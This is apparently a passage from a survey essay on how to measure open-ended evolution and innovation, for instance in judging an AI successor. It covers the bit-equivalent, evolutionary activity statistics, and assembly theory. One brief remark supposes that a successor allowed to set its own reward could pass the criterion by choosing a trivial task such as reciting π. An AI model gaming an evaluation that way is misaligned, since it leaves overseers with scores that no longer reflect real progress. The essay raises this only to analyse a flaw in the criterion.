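Here "inf" means the lowest value one can reach or approach. Suppose one of the eight machines pays 1 every time and the others pay nothing. Choosing without any information earns 1/8 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. Earning 1 every time takes the full 2.08 nats. Earning 1/2 on average takes only about 0.41 nats, because a tip that is right half the time carries much less information than one that is always right.

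If ρ_t is the agent's expected reward in round t, its average bit-equivalent over T rounds is

> B̄_T = (B_ρ₁ + B_ρ₂ + … + B_ρ_T) / T.

An environment is open-ended if, for some agent, this average grows at least in proportion to time, so that B̄_T ≥ cT for some constant c > 0 once T is large. Such an agent achieves open-ended learning.

### Why familiar problems fail

With eight machines to choose from, the bit-equivalent never exceeds log 8, no matter how long the agent plays, because identifying one of eight machines never takes more information than that. This holds even when the agent learns an unlimited amount. Suppose each machine always pays the same amount, which could be any number between 0 and 1. A single pull then reveals infinitely many decimal places of that machine's payout, but they are of no further use once the agent knows which machine is best.

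Even infinitely many machines provide little more useful information if their payoffs are independent. After T rounds the agent has tried at most T machines, and identifying the best of them takes at most log T nats. This limit is 6.9 nats after a thousand rounds and only doubles, to 13.8, after a million.

Other standard problems fail because information comes in too slowly. If the payoff depends on a fixed number of unknown quantities and the readings are noisy, each new reading improves the same estimates less than the one before, and the total information again grows only logarithmically.

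The random walk, which satisfied novelty and learnability, also fails if we reward an agent for predicting it. An agent that knows the rule has nothing left to learn. An agent that doesn't know whether the coin is fair can learn about the coin from T tosses, but only from the number of heads. That number has T + 1 possible values, so the agent learns at most log(T + 1) nats about the coin.

### The insatiable linear bandit

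Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does meet their definition, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It has infinitely many features, and in each round the agent switches on any finite number of them. The agent's payoff is the sum of the values of those features, plus noise. Each feature's value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1.

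A feature is worth including only if its value is positive, which is true of about 16 per cent of them. An agent that has fully learnt a feature switches it on if it is positive and leaves it off otherwise, so it gains on average

> E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083,

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal curve. Reaching an expected reward of 10 in this way takes about 120 features, of which the agent switches on about 19.

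Knowing which of the 120 features are positive takes a little over 50 nats. An agent may be able to earn a reward of 10 with less information, but it needs at least 20 nats, because each unit of expected reward requires at least two. To prove this, suppose an agent switches on x features on average. Because the mean value is −1, its expected reward without any information is −x. Using I nats of information to choose the features can add at most √(2xI). The total, −x + √(2xI), is greatest when x = I/2, where it equals I/2. Expected reward therefore never exceeds half the information in nats, so an agent whose reward rises steadily must use steadily more information.

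Standard algorithms can't keep the reward rising. Thompson sampling, one of the best known, draws a random guess about θ from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were right. For each feature the agent has never tried, the guess is positive 16 per cent of the time, so the agent switches the feature on that often, although its average value is −1. With a thousand untried features, this lowers the expected reward by about 159 per round. With infinitely many, the algorithm would switch on infinitely many at once, which the rules forbid.

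Restricting the agent to the first M features avoids the losses but limits the bit-equivalent to at most M log 2, because M features allow only 2ᴹ combinations. For 100 features, the limit is about 69 nats.

The algorithm that works divides time into stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and runs Thompson sampling within each stretch on a number of features proportional to the stretch's length. Trying untested features sacrifices some reward, but each stretch lasts long enough for the agent to make up the loss. Expected reward then grows in proportion to time, and so does the average bit-equivalent. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can do better than proportional growth here.

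An agent can meet the definition even if this growth is very slow. The proof requires the window to contain at most about one feature for every 18,000 rounds of the stretch. At that rate, the window would first cover 120 features in a stretch of about four million rounds. A practical agent could probably widen the window much faster, since the constants in such proofs tend to be loose.

The gains can also be extremely small. In a variant of the problem, a logistic function converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This environment is still open-ended, because each step closer to 1 requires more information. The proof uses an agent that tries one new feature per round, without noise, and keeps the good ones. The formulas in the proof imply that its expected shortfall from a perfect score after t rounds is at most about 4.5 × 0.943ᵗ, which is less than 0.00004 after 200 rounds. All its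 later learning combined raises its expected score by less than 0.00004, yet its average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time. The 2023 definition had the same problem with an agent that keeps approaching its top speed.

### What the definition would say about a successor

The definition applies to environments, not agents. If the universe is open-ended in this sense, it is open-ended whether humans, an AI successor or nobody lives in it, because the condition requires only that some agent could keep improving. A criterion for judging successors would have to use the companion notion of an agent that achieves open-ended learning. An agent either achieves it or doesn't, so two successors could both qualify even if one improved a million times faster than the other.

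The result also depends on what the agent's designer already knows. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as random to represent the designer's uncertainty before the agent starts. The more the designer knows, the less information remains to be found and the lower the bit-equivalent, so the same successor in the same world could meet the definition if its designer knew little but not if its designer knew a lot. The designer's prior beliefs thus play a part similar to that of an observer watching the artifacts, which this definition does not include.

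The definition also applies only to bandits, as Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge. In a bandit problem, nothing the agent does changes the options or payoffs in later rounds. A successor would change its world all the time, by building things and using things up, so the definition does not yet cover anything much like a civilisation.

### Where the reward comes from

This definition falls short of the successor criterion mainly because it takes the reward function as an input. Someone has to specify the reward for each action before calculating a bit-equivalent, and the calculation is the same whatever the reward represents. Endless improvement at a worthless or cruel task would therefore score as well as endless improvement at medicine.

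*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, has a good example of a worthless task. A geometry teacher pays a student to recite the digits of π. The more digits the student gets right, the more the teacher pays, and a mistake costs money. The paper predates the bit-equivalent, so the following calculation is not from it. Suppose the teacher pays one dollar per digit, a mistake costs what the right answer would have earned, and the student starts out knowing none of the digits. Each extra dollar of expected pay then requires about log 10, or 2.3, more nats of information. A student who tries a new digit on a fixed share of days earns steadily more, so the game is open-ended.

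If the pay doubles with each digit instead, the game is no longer open-ended. A hundred correct digits now earn about 10³⁰ dollars, so a student who recited them on one day in 10²⁷ and stayed silent otherwise would average more than a thousand dollars a day. A choice that is almost always silence carries almost no information, so the bit-equivalent of every reward level is zero. The task and the student's knowledge are the same in both versions, so the result depends on the scale of the reward as well as on what the reward is for.

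Another problem is that mutual information does not account for the effort of computing. The digits of π are fixed and anyone can compute them, so strictly they carry no information, and neither does any theorem that follows from known axioms. A successor that did only mathematics, however brilliant, would have learnt nothing by this measure.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, argue that when a scientist assigns a system its goal, the resulting measure of useful information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They instead count the information that a system needs to keep itself in existence, which they measure by comparing how well it survives with and without its knowledge of its surroundings. A bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to starve if we move it to a random forest,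 so its memory of the hiding places counts, whereas moving a rock to another field doesn't affect how long the rock lasts. This measure replaces the scientist's goal with survival, and a successor that was very good at surviving might care about nothing else.

A fixed reward also fits badly with the idea of expanding what can be valued. Weaver Weinbaum's version of the criterion requires new goals, whereas the bit-equivalent measures progress towards a fixed goal. Cao and Yang describe a "verifier gap", in which the value of a new concept may not register on any measure that exists when someone invents it. Entropy and the gene mattered because they made possible theories and technologies that people came to value, not because they raised a score scientists were already keeping. The reward function could change over time, but somebody would have to decide how. If the successor decided, it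 could pass by giving itself a task like reciting π.

### Other definitions that include usefulness

Several other recent proposals also require usefulness, and they too need someone to supply the standard. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores an AI agent's solution to a problem on two scales. Performance gain is how far the solution beats the best known one, and novelty is how much its method differs from the nearest known method, counted only if the solution works. A solution that does well on both is a breakthrough, while a new method that merely matches the best known result is a conceptual innovation. The performance measure comes with each task. The researchers began with 197 candidate tasks and kept 18, dropping those whose scoring they could not fix and leaving out problems that nobody had yet solved. Their definition works where people already agree on what counts as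 better, but someone judging an AI successor has no such agreement to rely on.

Functional information, a measure from biology, is the closest relative of the bit-equivalent. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose as a law of nature that selection for a function increases functional information over time. The functional information of a given level of performance is −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. If one RNA sequence in a million binds a certain molecule strongly enough, that level of binding has about 20 bits. As with the eight slot machines, the number of possible configurations limits functional information, so it can grow forever only if that number grows too. An enzyme has a lot of functional information for the reaction it speeds up and little or none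 for most others. Wong and colleagues argue that this dependence on context is not subjective, because one can specify the function objectively. That lets people agree on the number once they have chosen a function, but it gives them no reason to choose one function over another.

Cao and Yang propose a test for new concepts that needs no reward. A concept must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own description, and it must make solvable some tasks that were too hard for the available effort. "Number" passes easily because it applies to any collection of things. This test is closer to the successor criterion because it checks whether a concept widens what one can achieve, but somebody still has to choose the family of tasks.

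Creativity researchers have dealt with the same issue for longer. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) explain that the standard definition of creativity requires a product to be both novel and valuable, whereas definitions of open-endedness have tended to require continual novelty or complexity. They ask whether the value could be adaptive success, meaning how well something copes with its environment, and note that creativity researchers disagree about what value is. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) treats open-endedness as insufficient for creativity, because a system may produce novel, learnable artifacts without addressing value or meaning. It adds constraints based on value, which has to come from somewhere other than open-endedness.

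## Evolutionary activity: persistence, diversity and new components

Natural selection tends to preserve genes that help their carriers and remove those that harm them, so a biologist can take a gene's persistence as a sign of usefulness without deciding what is worth having. In the early 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard used this idea to measure evolution in simulated worlds. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) presents the version of the method that most researchers still start from. The method requires neither a reward function nor an observer who makes predictions.

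### Counting how long things last

The method treats an evolving system as a population of components that appear, persist and disappear. A component may be a gene, a genotype (an organism's complete genetic makeup), a species or a family of species. The researcher must choose one of these levels before counting.

Each component i has a counter, its evolutionary activity aᵢ(t), which in the simplest version is just its age:

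> Δᵢ(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise
>
> aᵢ(t) = the sum of Δᵢ up to time t while the component exists, and 0 once it is extinct

Three statistics summarise the counters:

> Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0
>
> Mean cumulative activity: Ā(t) = (the sum of all aᵢ(t)) / D(t)
>
> New activity: A_new(t) = (the sum of those aᵢ(t) that lie between a₀ and a₁) / D(t)

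The lower limit, a₀, is the age at which a component's survival begins to look like the result of merit instead of luck. The upper limit, a₁, is slightly higher, so a component between the two has only recently reached that age.

Suppose a system has three components. A exists throughout, B exists for the first three steps, and C appears at step 3. Let the band for new activity contain only age 3.

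| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity of B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity of C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

At step 3, A and B both reach age 3, so new activity is (3 + 3)/3 = 2. B then goes extinct, which removes its three points from the total, but the mean still rises because both survivors are a step older. If A went on to survive alone for a million steps, the mean would reach a million although nothing new had appeared. New activity would be zero throughout, so the method needs both numbers.

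### Subtracting luck

To estimate how long components would last by luck alone, researchers run a neutral shadow, a copy of the system without selection. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen organism dies in the shadow. The mutation rate is the same in both. Because parents and deaths in the shadow are chosen at random, being well adapted doesn't help a component last there.

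The value of a₀ comes from comparing the real run with the shadow. Short-lived components are relatively more common in the shadow and long-lived ones in the real run, so the age at which the two distributions cross is a natural threshold. In one run of Echo, a simulated ecology, they crossed at about 210,000 time steps, and Bedau and his co-authors set the band from 170,000 to 250,000. They also subtracted the shadow's activity from the real system's. If nothing was left, they concluded that the system showed no adaptive activity.

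The 1998 paper sorted long-run behaviour into three classes. Bedau later added a class for systems in which old components last but nothing new succeeds, and others split the top class according to what grows. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) merged the versions into a single numbering.

| Long-run behaviour | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Class in 1998 | Class in 2019 |
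|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | 1 | 1 |
| Unbounded but uncreative | bounded | zero | unbounded | none | 2 |
| Bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded | 2 | 3 |
| Unbounded, through diversity | unbounded | positive | bounded | 3 | 4a |
| Unbounded, through persistence | bounded | positive | unbounded | none | 4b |
| Unbounded, through both | unbounded | positive | unbounded | none | 4c |

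"Unbounded" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary mathematics. A statistic f(t) is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by t, stays above zero as t goes to infinity, so it must grow at least in proportion to time. If the number of species grew like the square root of time, it would eventually pass any limit but still be bounded under this definition. A statistic is positive if its average over all time so far does not shrink to zero. Both definitions concern infinite time, so a finite record can only suggest whether a statistic meets them.

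### The fossil record

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) compared the fossil record with two simulations. Evita, much like Tierra, is a world of self-copying programs, and Bugs has creatures that evolve strategies for moving around. Diversity and total activity rose strongly in the fossil record but not in either simulation.

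The 1998 study repeated the comparison with Echo, which John Holland had designed to show natural selection building complex structures. Echo's agents carry strings of letters that determine whom they fight, trade with and mate with. For the fossils, the researchers used two catalogues of when families of species first and last appear, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other covering 3,358 families of marine animals. They counted families because the record of individual species is too patchy. Despite the mass extinctions, diversity kept growing over roughly the past half-billion years, new activity stayed positive and mean activity levelled off, so life fell in the top class.

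When Echo ran with almost no mutation, a single genotype took over. Its counter rose by one at every step, but so did the shadow's, so subtracting the shadow's count left zero. With extremely high mutation, nearly every child was a new genotype and none lasted long enough to show that it was adaptive. Adaptive activity appeared at moderate mutation rates when agents interacted often and the tax on their resources was fairly high. Even then diversity levelled off, so Echo's activity was bounded.

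The comparison was not quite even, because the fossil record has no shadow model. Bedau and his co-authors instead assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. A simple calculation, not taken from the literature, shows why this assumption matters. If families come and go purely by chance, each founding a new one every 20 million years on average and facing a constant risk of extinction that gives it an average life of 25 million years, the number of families grows by about 1 per cent every million years. The average age of the living families settles at 20 million years, and a constant share of them is always young. By the rules used for the fossils, this process belongs in the top class, although it involves no selection at all. Biologists have excellent reasons, independent of these statistics, for thinking that the history of life did involve selection.

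Geography could also account for some of the growth. Standish (2000) points out in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that the supercontinent Pangaea broke up while much of the rise in diversity was happening. Six continents hold more species than one continent of the same total area. Using a standard relation between area and number of species, he estimates that the break-up alone would multiply diversity by about 6^0.7, or 3.5.

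### Growing into empty space

Bedau and his co-authors challenged other researchers to build an artificial system in the top class. Carlo Maley responded with four deliberately tiny models, described in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999). Each begins with a single species in the middle of a 256 by 256 grid. A genotype is a string of 32 bits, and a species spreads by copying itself into neighbouring squares, sometimes with a bit changed. Maley stopped the models before the grid filled up and averaged the results of 50 runs.

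The first model has no selection. Its diversity kept growing, but its components lasted exactly as long as those in its shadow, so it showed no adaptive activity. The second model gives an advantage to genotypes that differ from their neighbours. Its diversity and mean activity rose, but its new activity fell towards zero.

In the third model the species are parasites, and each square has a fixed host with its own string of bits. A parasite can displace a neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour does. Diversity and mean activity grew without apparent limit and new activity kept rising, so Maley judged that the model passed. The fourth model lets the hosts evolve too, so they can escape being matched. Each side kept making the other's adaptations obsolete, so mean activity levelled off, while diversity grew and new activity stayed above the shadow's, the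 same combination as in the fossil record.

Maley did not think he had created anything like life. He wrote that no one would be satisfied with the third model as an open-ended system, because its niches are ready-made and its products would never surprise anybody. The models passed mainly because they had empty space to grow into. He suggested that many existing simulations would probably pass too if researchers looked at them before they ran out of empty space.

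Alastair Channon, who works on the same problem, rejected both passes for three reasons. The third model had less new activity than its shadow throughout, and Maley had only extrapolated that it would overtake the shadow. The fourth had a lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley had also examined both models only during their early growth. The first two objections are right if one subtracts the shadow as the 1998 method requires. The third also raises a problem for the method itself, because Maley argues that life on Earth is still in its growth phase, with most of the sunlight that reaches the planet unused. If he is right, the same objection applies to the biosphere, and observations made during growth cannot show that it is unbounded.

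### Ecolab and Geb

Russell Standish's Ecolab models an ecology with equations for how each species' population changes as it competes with, eats or is eaten by others. Mutation adds new species with slightly different properties. When Standish varied the mutation rate, very low rates produced a stable, uncreative ecology and very high rates produced constant turnover without adaptation. At intermediate rates, new species kept succeeding but diversity was bounded. He attributed this limit to the food web. As the number of species grew, the ecology could sustain a smaller share of the possible links between them, but mutation added links as often as it removed them.

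Two years later Standish, in *Diversity Evolution*, biased mutation strongly towards removing links, so that new species tended to be specialists with few connections. Diversity then grew without apparent limit and Ecolab entered the top class. This is some evidence that specialisation matters in nature, but it also means that changing one setting in a set of equations was enough to put Ecolab in the same class as the biosphere. Standish notes that diversity is a count of parts, and that a junkyard can contain the same parts as a car. He argues that it is still a good proxy for the complexity of an ecosystem, at least in models like his.

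Geb is the best-known system to pass the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes it as a world of at most 400 agents on a 20 by 20 grid. Each agent's genes specify rules for growing a neural network, which controls whether it mates, kills the agent in front of it, turns or moves. The program sets no goal, so whether an agent leaves descendants depends on its own behaviour and that of others. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate. Rivals then appeared that could turn to face these agents and hold their direction.

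Channon first counted complete growth rules as components, but many mutations altered a rule without altering the network it produced. He therefore counted only the parts of a rule that usually make a difference, and only in rules that an agent actually used. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, diversity stayed bounded, as it had to in such a small world. Mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive, so Geb was unbounded through persistence.

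Having passed the test, Channon looked for faults in it and found two. A single component that never dies makes the mean rise forever, so he replaced the mean with the median. The shadow was also unreliable, because after millions of steps of random selection it no longer resembled the population it was supposed to shadow. He therefore reset it to match the real population every thousand steps and subtracted luck from each component separately:

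> Δᵢᴺ(t) = (1 if i exists in the real run) − (1 if i exists in the shadow)

The table of three components illustrates this. Suppose that each component has a single carrier and that the shadow resets after every step. The only death is B's, at step 4, when there are three organisms. The shadow copies that death by killing one of the three at random, so A survives in the shadow with probability 2/3, and its counter gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 on average. At every other step A is certain to exist in both runs, so its counter gains nothing. After five steps A's raw activity is 5, but its normalised activity averages only 1/3, because it survived only one event that could have killed it.

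Geb also passed the revised test. Of 20 runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated, which Channon attributed to the small population. The other 15 showed rising median activity and positive new activity. The counters therefore indicate continuing adaptation, but Channon reported that it becomes impossible in practice to understand, or even identify, the new behaviours as they emerge. Seeing Geb's earlier agents might not help a human predict the later ones, in which case Geb would pass this test but fail the learnability condition in Google DeepMind's definition.

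### Attempts to break the test

Channon's claim raises the question of whether any system could pass with enough tuning. Stout and Spector (2005), in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, deliberately tried to get an unbounded reading from systems that nobody would think lifelike, and failed. Channon reports that simple fitness rules in their experiments seemed to force a trade-off between innovation and persistence. Rules that keep rewarding new components tend to make the old ones useless, while rules that keep the old ones useful leave little room for new ones. Passing requires both innovation and persistence, and Stout and Spector thought no simple, uninteresting rule was likely to achieve that.

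This failed attempt is evidence for the improved version of the test, with Channon's changes to the shadow, though someone else may succeed. Dolson and colleagues consider it relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being open-ended in any usual sense. They also found a gap in Channon's repair. If 51 per cent of a population's components never change because selection preserves them, the median age rises forever, no matter what happens to the other 49 per cent.

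The improved test has been hard for later systems to pass. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied it to ToLSim, a simulation in which creatures move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. They counted each value of each inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component. Raw total activity seemed unbounded in 8 of 20 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After they subtracted the shadow, both total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye, and they suggest that ToLSim might do better if individuals or species were counted as the components.

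### Changing the measures

Dolson and colleagues concluded that asking whether a system is open-ended had been largely unproductive, and that open-endedness is more like a continuum. Their toolbox, MODES, has four separate measures:

- Change is how far the meaningful information in the population differs from before.
- Novelty is how much of that information has never appeared before.
- Complexity is how much information the components contain.
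- Ecology is how varied the coexisting components are.

A population that alternates between two genotypes shows change but no novelty. The other two measures can rise indefinitely only if novelty continues.

Replacing persistence with change deals with the frozen 51 per cent, because unchanged components no longer add to the score. MODES also filters out noise without switching off selection throughout the system. The measures gave the expected results on two systems the team already understood, a family of abstract fitness landscapes and Avida, a descendant of Tierra. This is reasonable evidence that the measures track what their names suggest, but only for systems of that kind.

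Lisa Soros had already used an early version of the framework to study Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their own colours. She removed, one at a time, three features that she suspected open-ended evolution needs, such as the requirement to meet some minimal criterion before reproducing. Change and novelty depended on all three. Comparisons like this are easier with several graded measures than with a single verdict. But MODES provides no weights for its measures, so anyone ranking two successors would have to decide how much novelty makes up for a loss of ecology.

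The most recent large application, by Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, changes what the counters count. Flow-Lenia is a grid on which a fixed amount of matter flows about and gathers into creature-like shapes. The matter carries the parameters of the rule that moves it, so patches with different parameters compete by converting each other's matter. Each distinct set of parameters is a component. One measure adds a component's mass to its counter at each step, so that large, long-lived components score highest. The other, non-neutral activity, adds something only when a component's share of the matter rises:

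> increment = total mass × (rise in share)²

If the total mass is 100, a jump in share from 10 to 30 per cent adds 100 × 0.2² = 4, while two separate rises of ten points add only 1 each. A component whose share is stable adds nothing. This measure therefore gives more weight to rapid takeovers, whereas the original gave more weight to older components.

Plantec and colleagues ran each simulation for 500,000 steps from five random starting points. Activity fell as the mutation rate rose, roughly in proportion to the rate to the power −0.5 for non-neutral activity and −0.71 for the count based on mass. They also compared the basic world with one where creatures had to find food and one where matter was continually removed and replaced with random new creatures. Both variants scored significantly higher than the basic world, but their total amount of matter could change, and the order reversed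 when the researchers divided by it. The researchers also doubt their choice of component, because it treats two sets of parameters that differ only slightly as different species, while the parameters visibly move in clusters that look more like species.

### Choosing the components

The Flow-Lenia reversal shows how much the readings depend on choices that the formulas leave open. The researcher decides what a component is, what adds to its counter, and how to correct for luck and size. Two people who make the same choices will get the same numbers from the same data, whatever their taste in results. But the statistics give no reason to prefer one set of choices over another, so they still depend on the researcher's judgement about what to count.

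Bedau and his co-authors acknowledged a related weakness, which they called the emergence problem. Because the components must be defined in advance, the statistics cannot directly detect a new kind of component. They replied that a major innovation would often show up at other levels. Someone counting cell types, for example, would see a burst of activity when multicellular life began. This works if the new kind of thing is built from the old kind. But a successor's most important inventions might not correspond to anything on a list made beforehand. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) accept that general statistics are not enough and that researchers also need measures designed for each system.

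The statistics avoid some of the false positives of the observer-based definition. If each frame of television static is a component, each component disappears after one step, so diversity stays at one and nothing accumulates. The random walk and the quantity that drifts back to its average also fail to qualify as open-ended if each position is a component, because the system holds only one position at a time.

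### Cultures and their records

Human culture is the natural candidate for a second open-ended system, and the one most like a successor. Bedau and his co-authors speculated in 1998 that the global economy and internet traffic might belong in the top class. Borg, Buskell and colleagues argue in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) that human culture is open-ended and that no other animal's is. They distinguish tall traditions, which build on earlier achievements, from wide repertoires of many separate traditions. The activity statistics cannot distinguish the two, because a counter records how long something has lasted and not what it was built on.

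Patents are also hard to measure this way. A patent stays on record forever, so if its counter rose for as long as it existed, the counter would rise without limit. Counting citations from later patents instead would track whether inventors still use the idea, but the results would depend on the habits of patent lawyers and examiners, and a neutral shadow would need a model of random citation.

Even with a perfect record, the statistics can exclude a civilisation that meets the successor criterion. Suppose that a civilisation invents ten new arts every century and never loses one. The set of things it can value always grows and never loses a member, which satisfies the criterion in its strictest form. Suppose also that an art counts as new while it is between 100 and 200 years old. After 1,000 years there are 100 arts, ten of them in this age band with an average age of about 150, so new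 activity is 10 × 150/100 = 15. After 10,000 years there are 1,000 arts, still with ten in the band, so new activity is 1.5. After 100,000 years it is 0.15. New activity shrinks towards zero because the formula divides by diversity, so the civilisation does not qualify for the top class.

To qualify without losing any arts, the civilisation would have to invent new ones in proportion to the number it already had, so that the total grew exponentially. It could also qualify on persistence by forgetting old arts as fast as it made new ones, provided that most of the arts it kept went on ageing. The neutral shadow doesn't help, because if the civilisation loses no arts, the shadow loses none either and every normalised counter stays at zero. Counting new arts without dividing by the total would repair the statistic, but the test would then no longer measure what it measures for fossils.

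### Lasting and being worth having

Persistence beyond chance shows that something was good at surviving and spreading, which is what the measure is meant to show in biology. Borg and colleagues explain that the success of a cultural practice can mean either that it spreads well from mind to mind or that it benefits the people who follow it. They mention food taboos in Fiji that protect pregnant women from miscarriage, although the reason is not obvious to those who follow them. They also mention circumcision, including that of girls, which can persist because it demonstrates commitment to a group and protects a person from being shut out. Both customs last for reasons other than chance, so both would stand out clearly against a neutral shadow.

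The same is true of larger matters. Slavery has existed for thousands of years and surgical anaesthesia for less than two hundred, so slavery has a much higher activity count. Subtracting the persistence expected by chance would not change this, because slavery lasted by serving people with the power to maintain it. When vaccination wiped out smallpox in the wild in the 1970s, the diversity of human diseases fell by one and total activity fell by the many centuries smallpox had accumulated.

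A defender might reply that a successor would be wiser than slaveholders, and that its lasting components would mostly be good. That could be true, but it would be a fact about the successor's values, and we would have to establish it by other means before trusting the counters. Alternatively, we could count only components worth keeping. The statistics would then reflect value, but somebody would have to judge the value of every component before the counting began.

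## Assembly index and related measures of complexity

Assembly theory is meant to work without the long historical record and predefined list of components that the activity statistics need. Leroy Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, and Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University, developed it with colleagues to infer from a collection of objects how much selection it took to make them. If it worked for inventions as well as for molecules, an outsider could examine a successor's products and estimate how much selection produced them without having watched it happen.

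### Counting the joins

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if the builder can reuse anything made along the way. The word ABRACADABRA, built from single letters, has an assembly index of 7. Making ABRA takes three steps, and adding C, A, D and a second ABRA takes four more. Without reuse, the word would take ten steps.

| Step | Join | Result |
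|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | AB |
| 2 | AB + R | ABR |
| 3 | ABR + A | ABRA |
| 4 | ABRA + C | ABRAC |
| 5 | ABRAC + A | ABRACA |
| 6 | ABRACA + D | ABRACAD |
| 7 | ABRACAD + ABRA | ABRACADABRA |

ABRACADABRA has eleven letters, so building it one letter at a time would take ten joins. Adding the second ABRA as a single block saves three joins. No route saves more, because ABRA and parts of it are the only strings of two or more letters that occur twice. The assembly index is therefore 7.

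The assembly index describes the shortest possible route to an object, which may differ from how it was actually made. People write ABRACADABRA letter by letter, for example, rather than by joining reused pieces. In *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023) call this a conservative choice because the actual route is rarely known. Reuse can make the shortest route much shorter. A row of 1,024 A's takes only ten joins, because each join can double the length, whereas a random string of 1,024 letters takes hundreds.

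For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and a join merges an atom of one piece with an atom of another. According to *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025), the method requires objects to be finite, distinguishable, breakable into parts and persistent in time, and is still used most often in chemistry.

### Why copies matter

A high index alone doesn't show selection, because a random process can produce one very complicated object by accident. It is very unlikely to produce the same one twice. Each extra step multiplies the number of things that could have been built instead, so the chance of an accidental repeat falls extremely fast as the index rises. Sharma and colleagues therefore combine the index with the copy number, the number of identical copies of an object. The assembly of a collection is

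> A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

where aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its copy number, N is the total number of objects and the sum runs over all the kinds. Because the formula uses nᵢ − 1, an object with no duplicate adds nothing.

Suppose a bag holds 100 strings, of which 90 are AB (index 1) and 10 are ABRACADABRA (index 7). The copies of AB contribute 2.72 × 89/100 = 2.4 and the copies of ABRACADABRA contribute 1,097 × 9/100 = 98.7, so the bag's assembly is about 101. If we replace the ten copies of ABRACADABRA with ten distinct strings of index 7, the assembly drops to 2.4.

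The score depends far more on the index than on the number of copies. In a collection that contains only copies of one object, the copy term is (n − 1)/n, which rises from 1/2 for two copies toward 1 as copies are added. One more joining step multiplies the score by 2.72. Two copies of an object with an index of 16 therefore score about 4.4 million, which is more than the 3.3 million for a million copies of an object with an index of 15.

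*The Physics of Causation* (2026) adds an "assembly constant" to the formula. For molecules, this constant has units of energy per mole, but it has no obvious equivalent for a song or a proof.

### Looking for life with a mass spectrometer

Assembly theory's best evidence comes from the search for alien life. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) looked for a sign of life that does not depend on alien biochemistry resembling ours. They first simulated molecules forming at random, using three million branching trees of possible reactions. In this model, a molecule with an assembly index between 15 and 20 would form about once in 10²³ molecules, far too rarely for any instrument to detect.

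They then computed the index of about 2.5 million known compounds. Their algorithm doesn't always find the shortest route, so the values are upper bounds. For small molecules the index mostly follows weight, but above about 250 daltons (roughly 250 times the mass of a hydrogen atom) molecules of the same weight can have very different indices.

To avoid identifying each molecule, they used a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs molecules, breaks them up and weighs the fragments. A molecule with many different parts should break into many different fragments. Across more than a hundred molecules of known structure, the number of peaks in the fragment spectrum had a correlation of 0.89 with the computed index, so they could estimate the index of an unknown molecule by counting its peaks.

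They applied this to a varied set of samples:

- Living or made by living things: bacteria, yeast, seawater, peptides from urine, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and the cancer drug Taxol, a natural product.
- Made in the laboratory without biology: short peptides, spark-discharge mixtures that imitate the early Earth's chemistry, and the messy sugar mixtures of the formose reaction.
- Minerals: quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite.
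- Dead: coal and burnt yeast.
- Blinded, so that the team did not know their origin: a piece of the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment, and biological material about 30,000 and 14 million years old.

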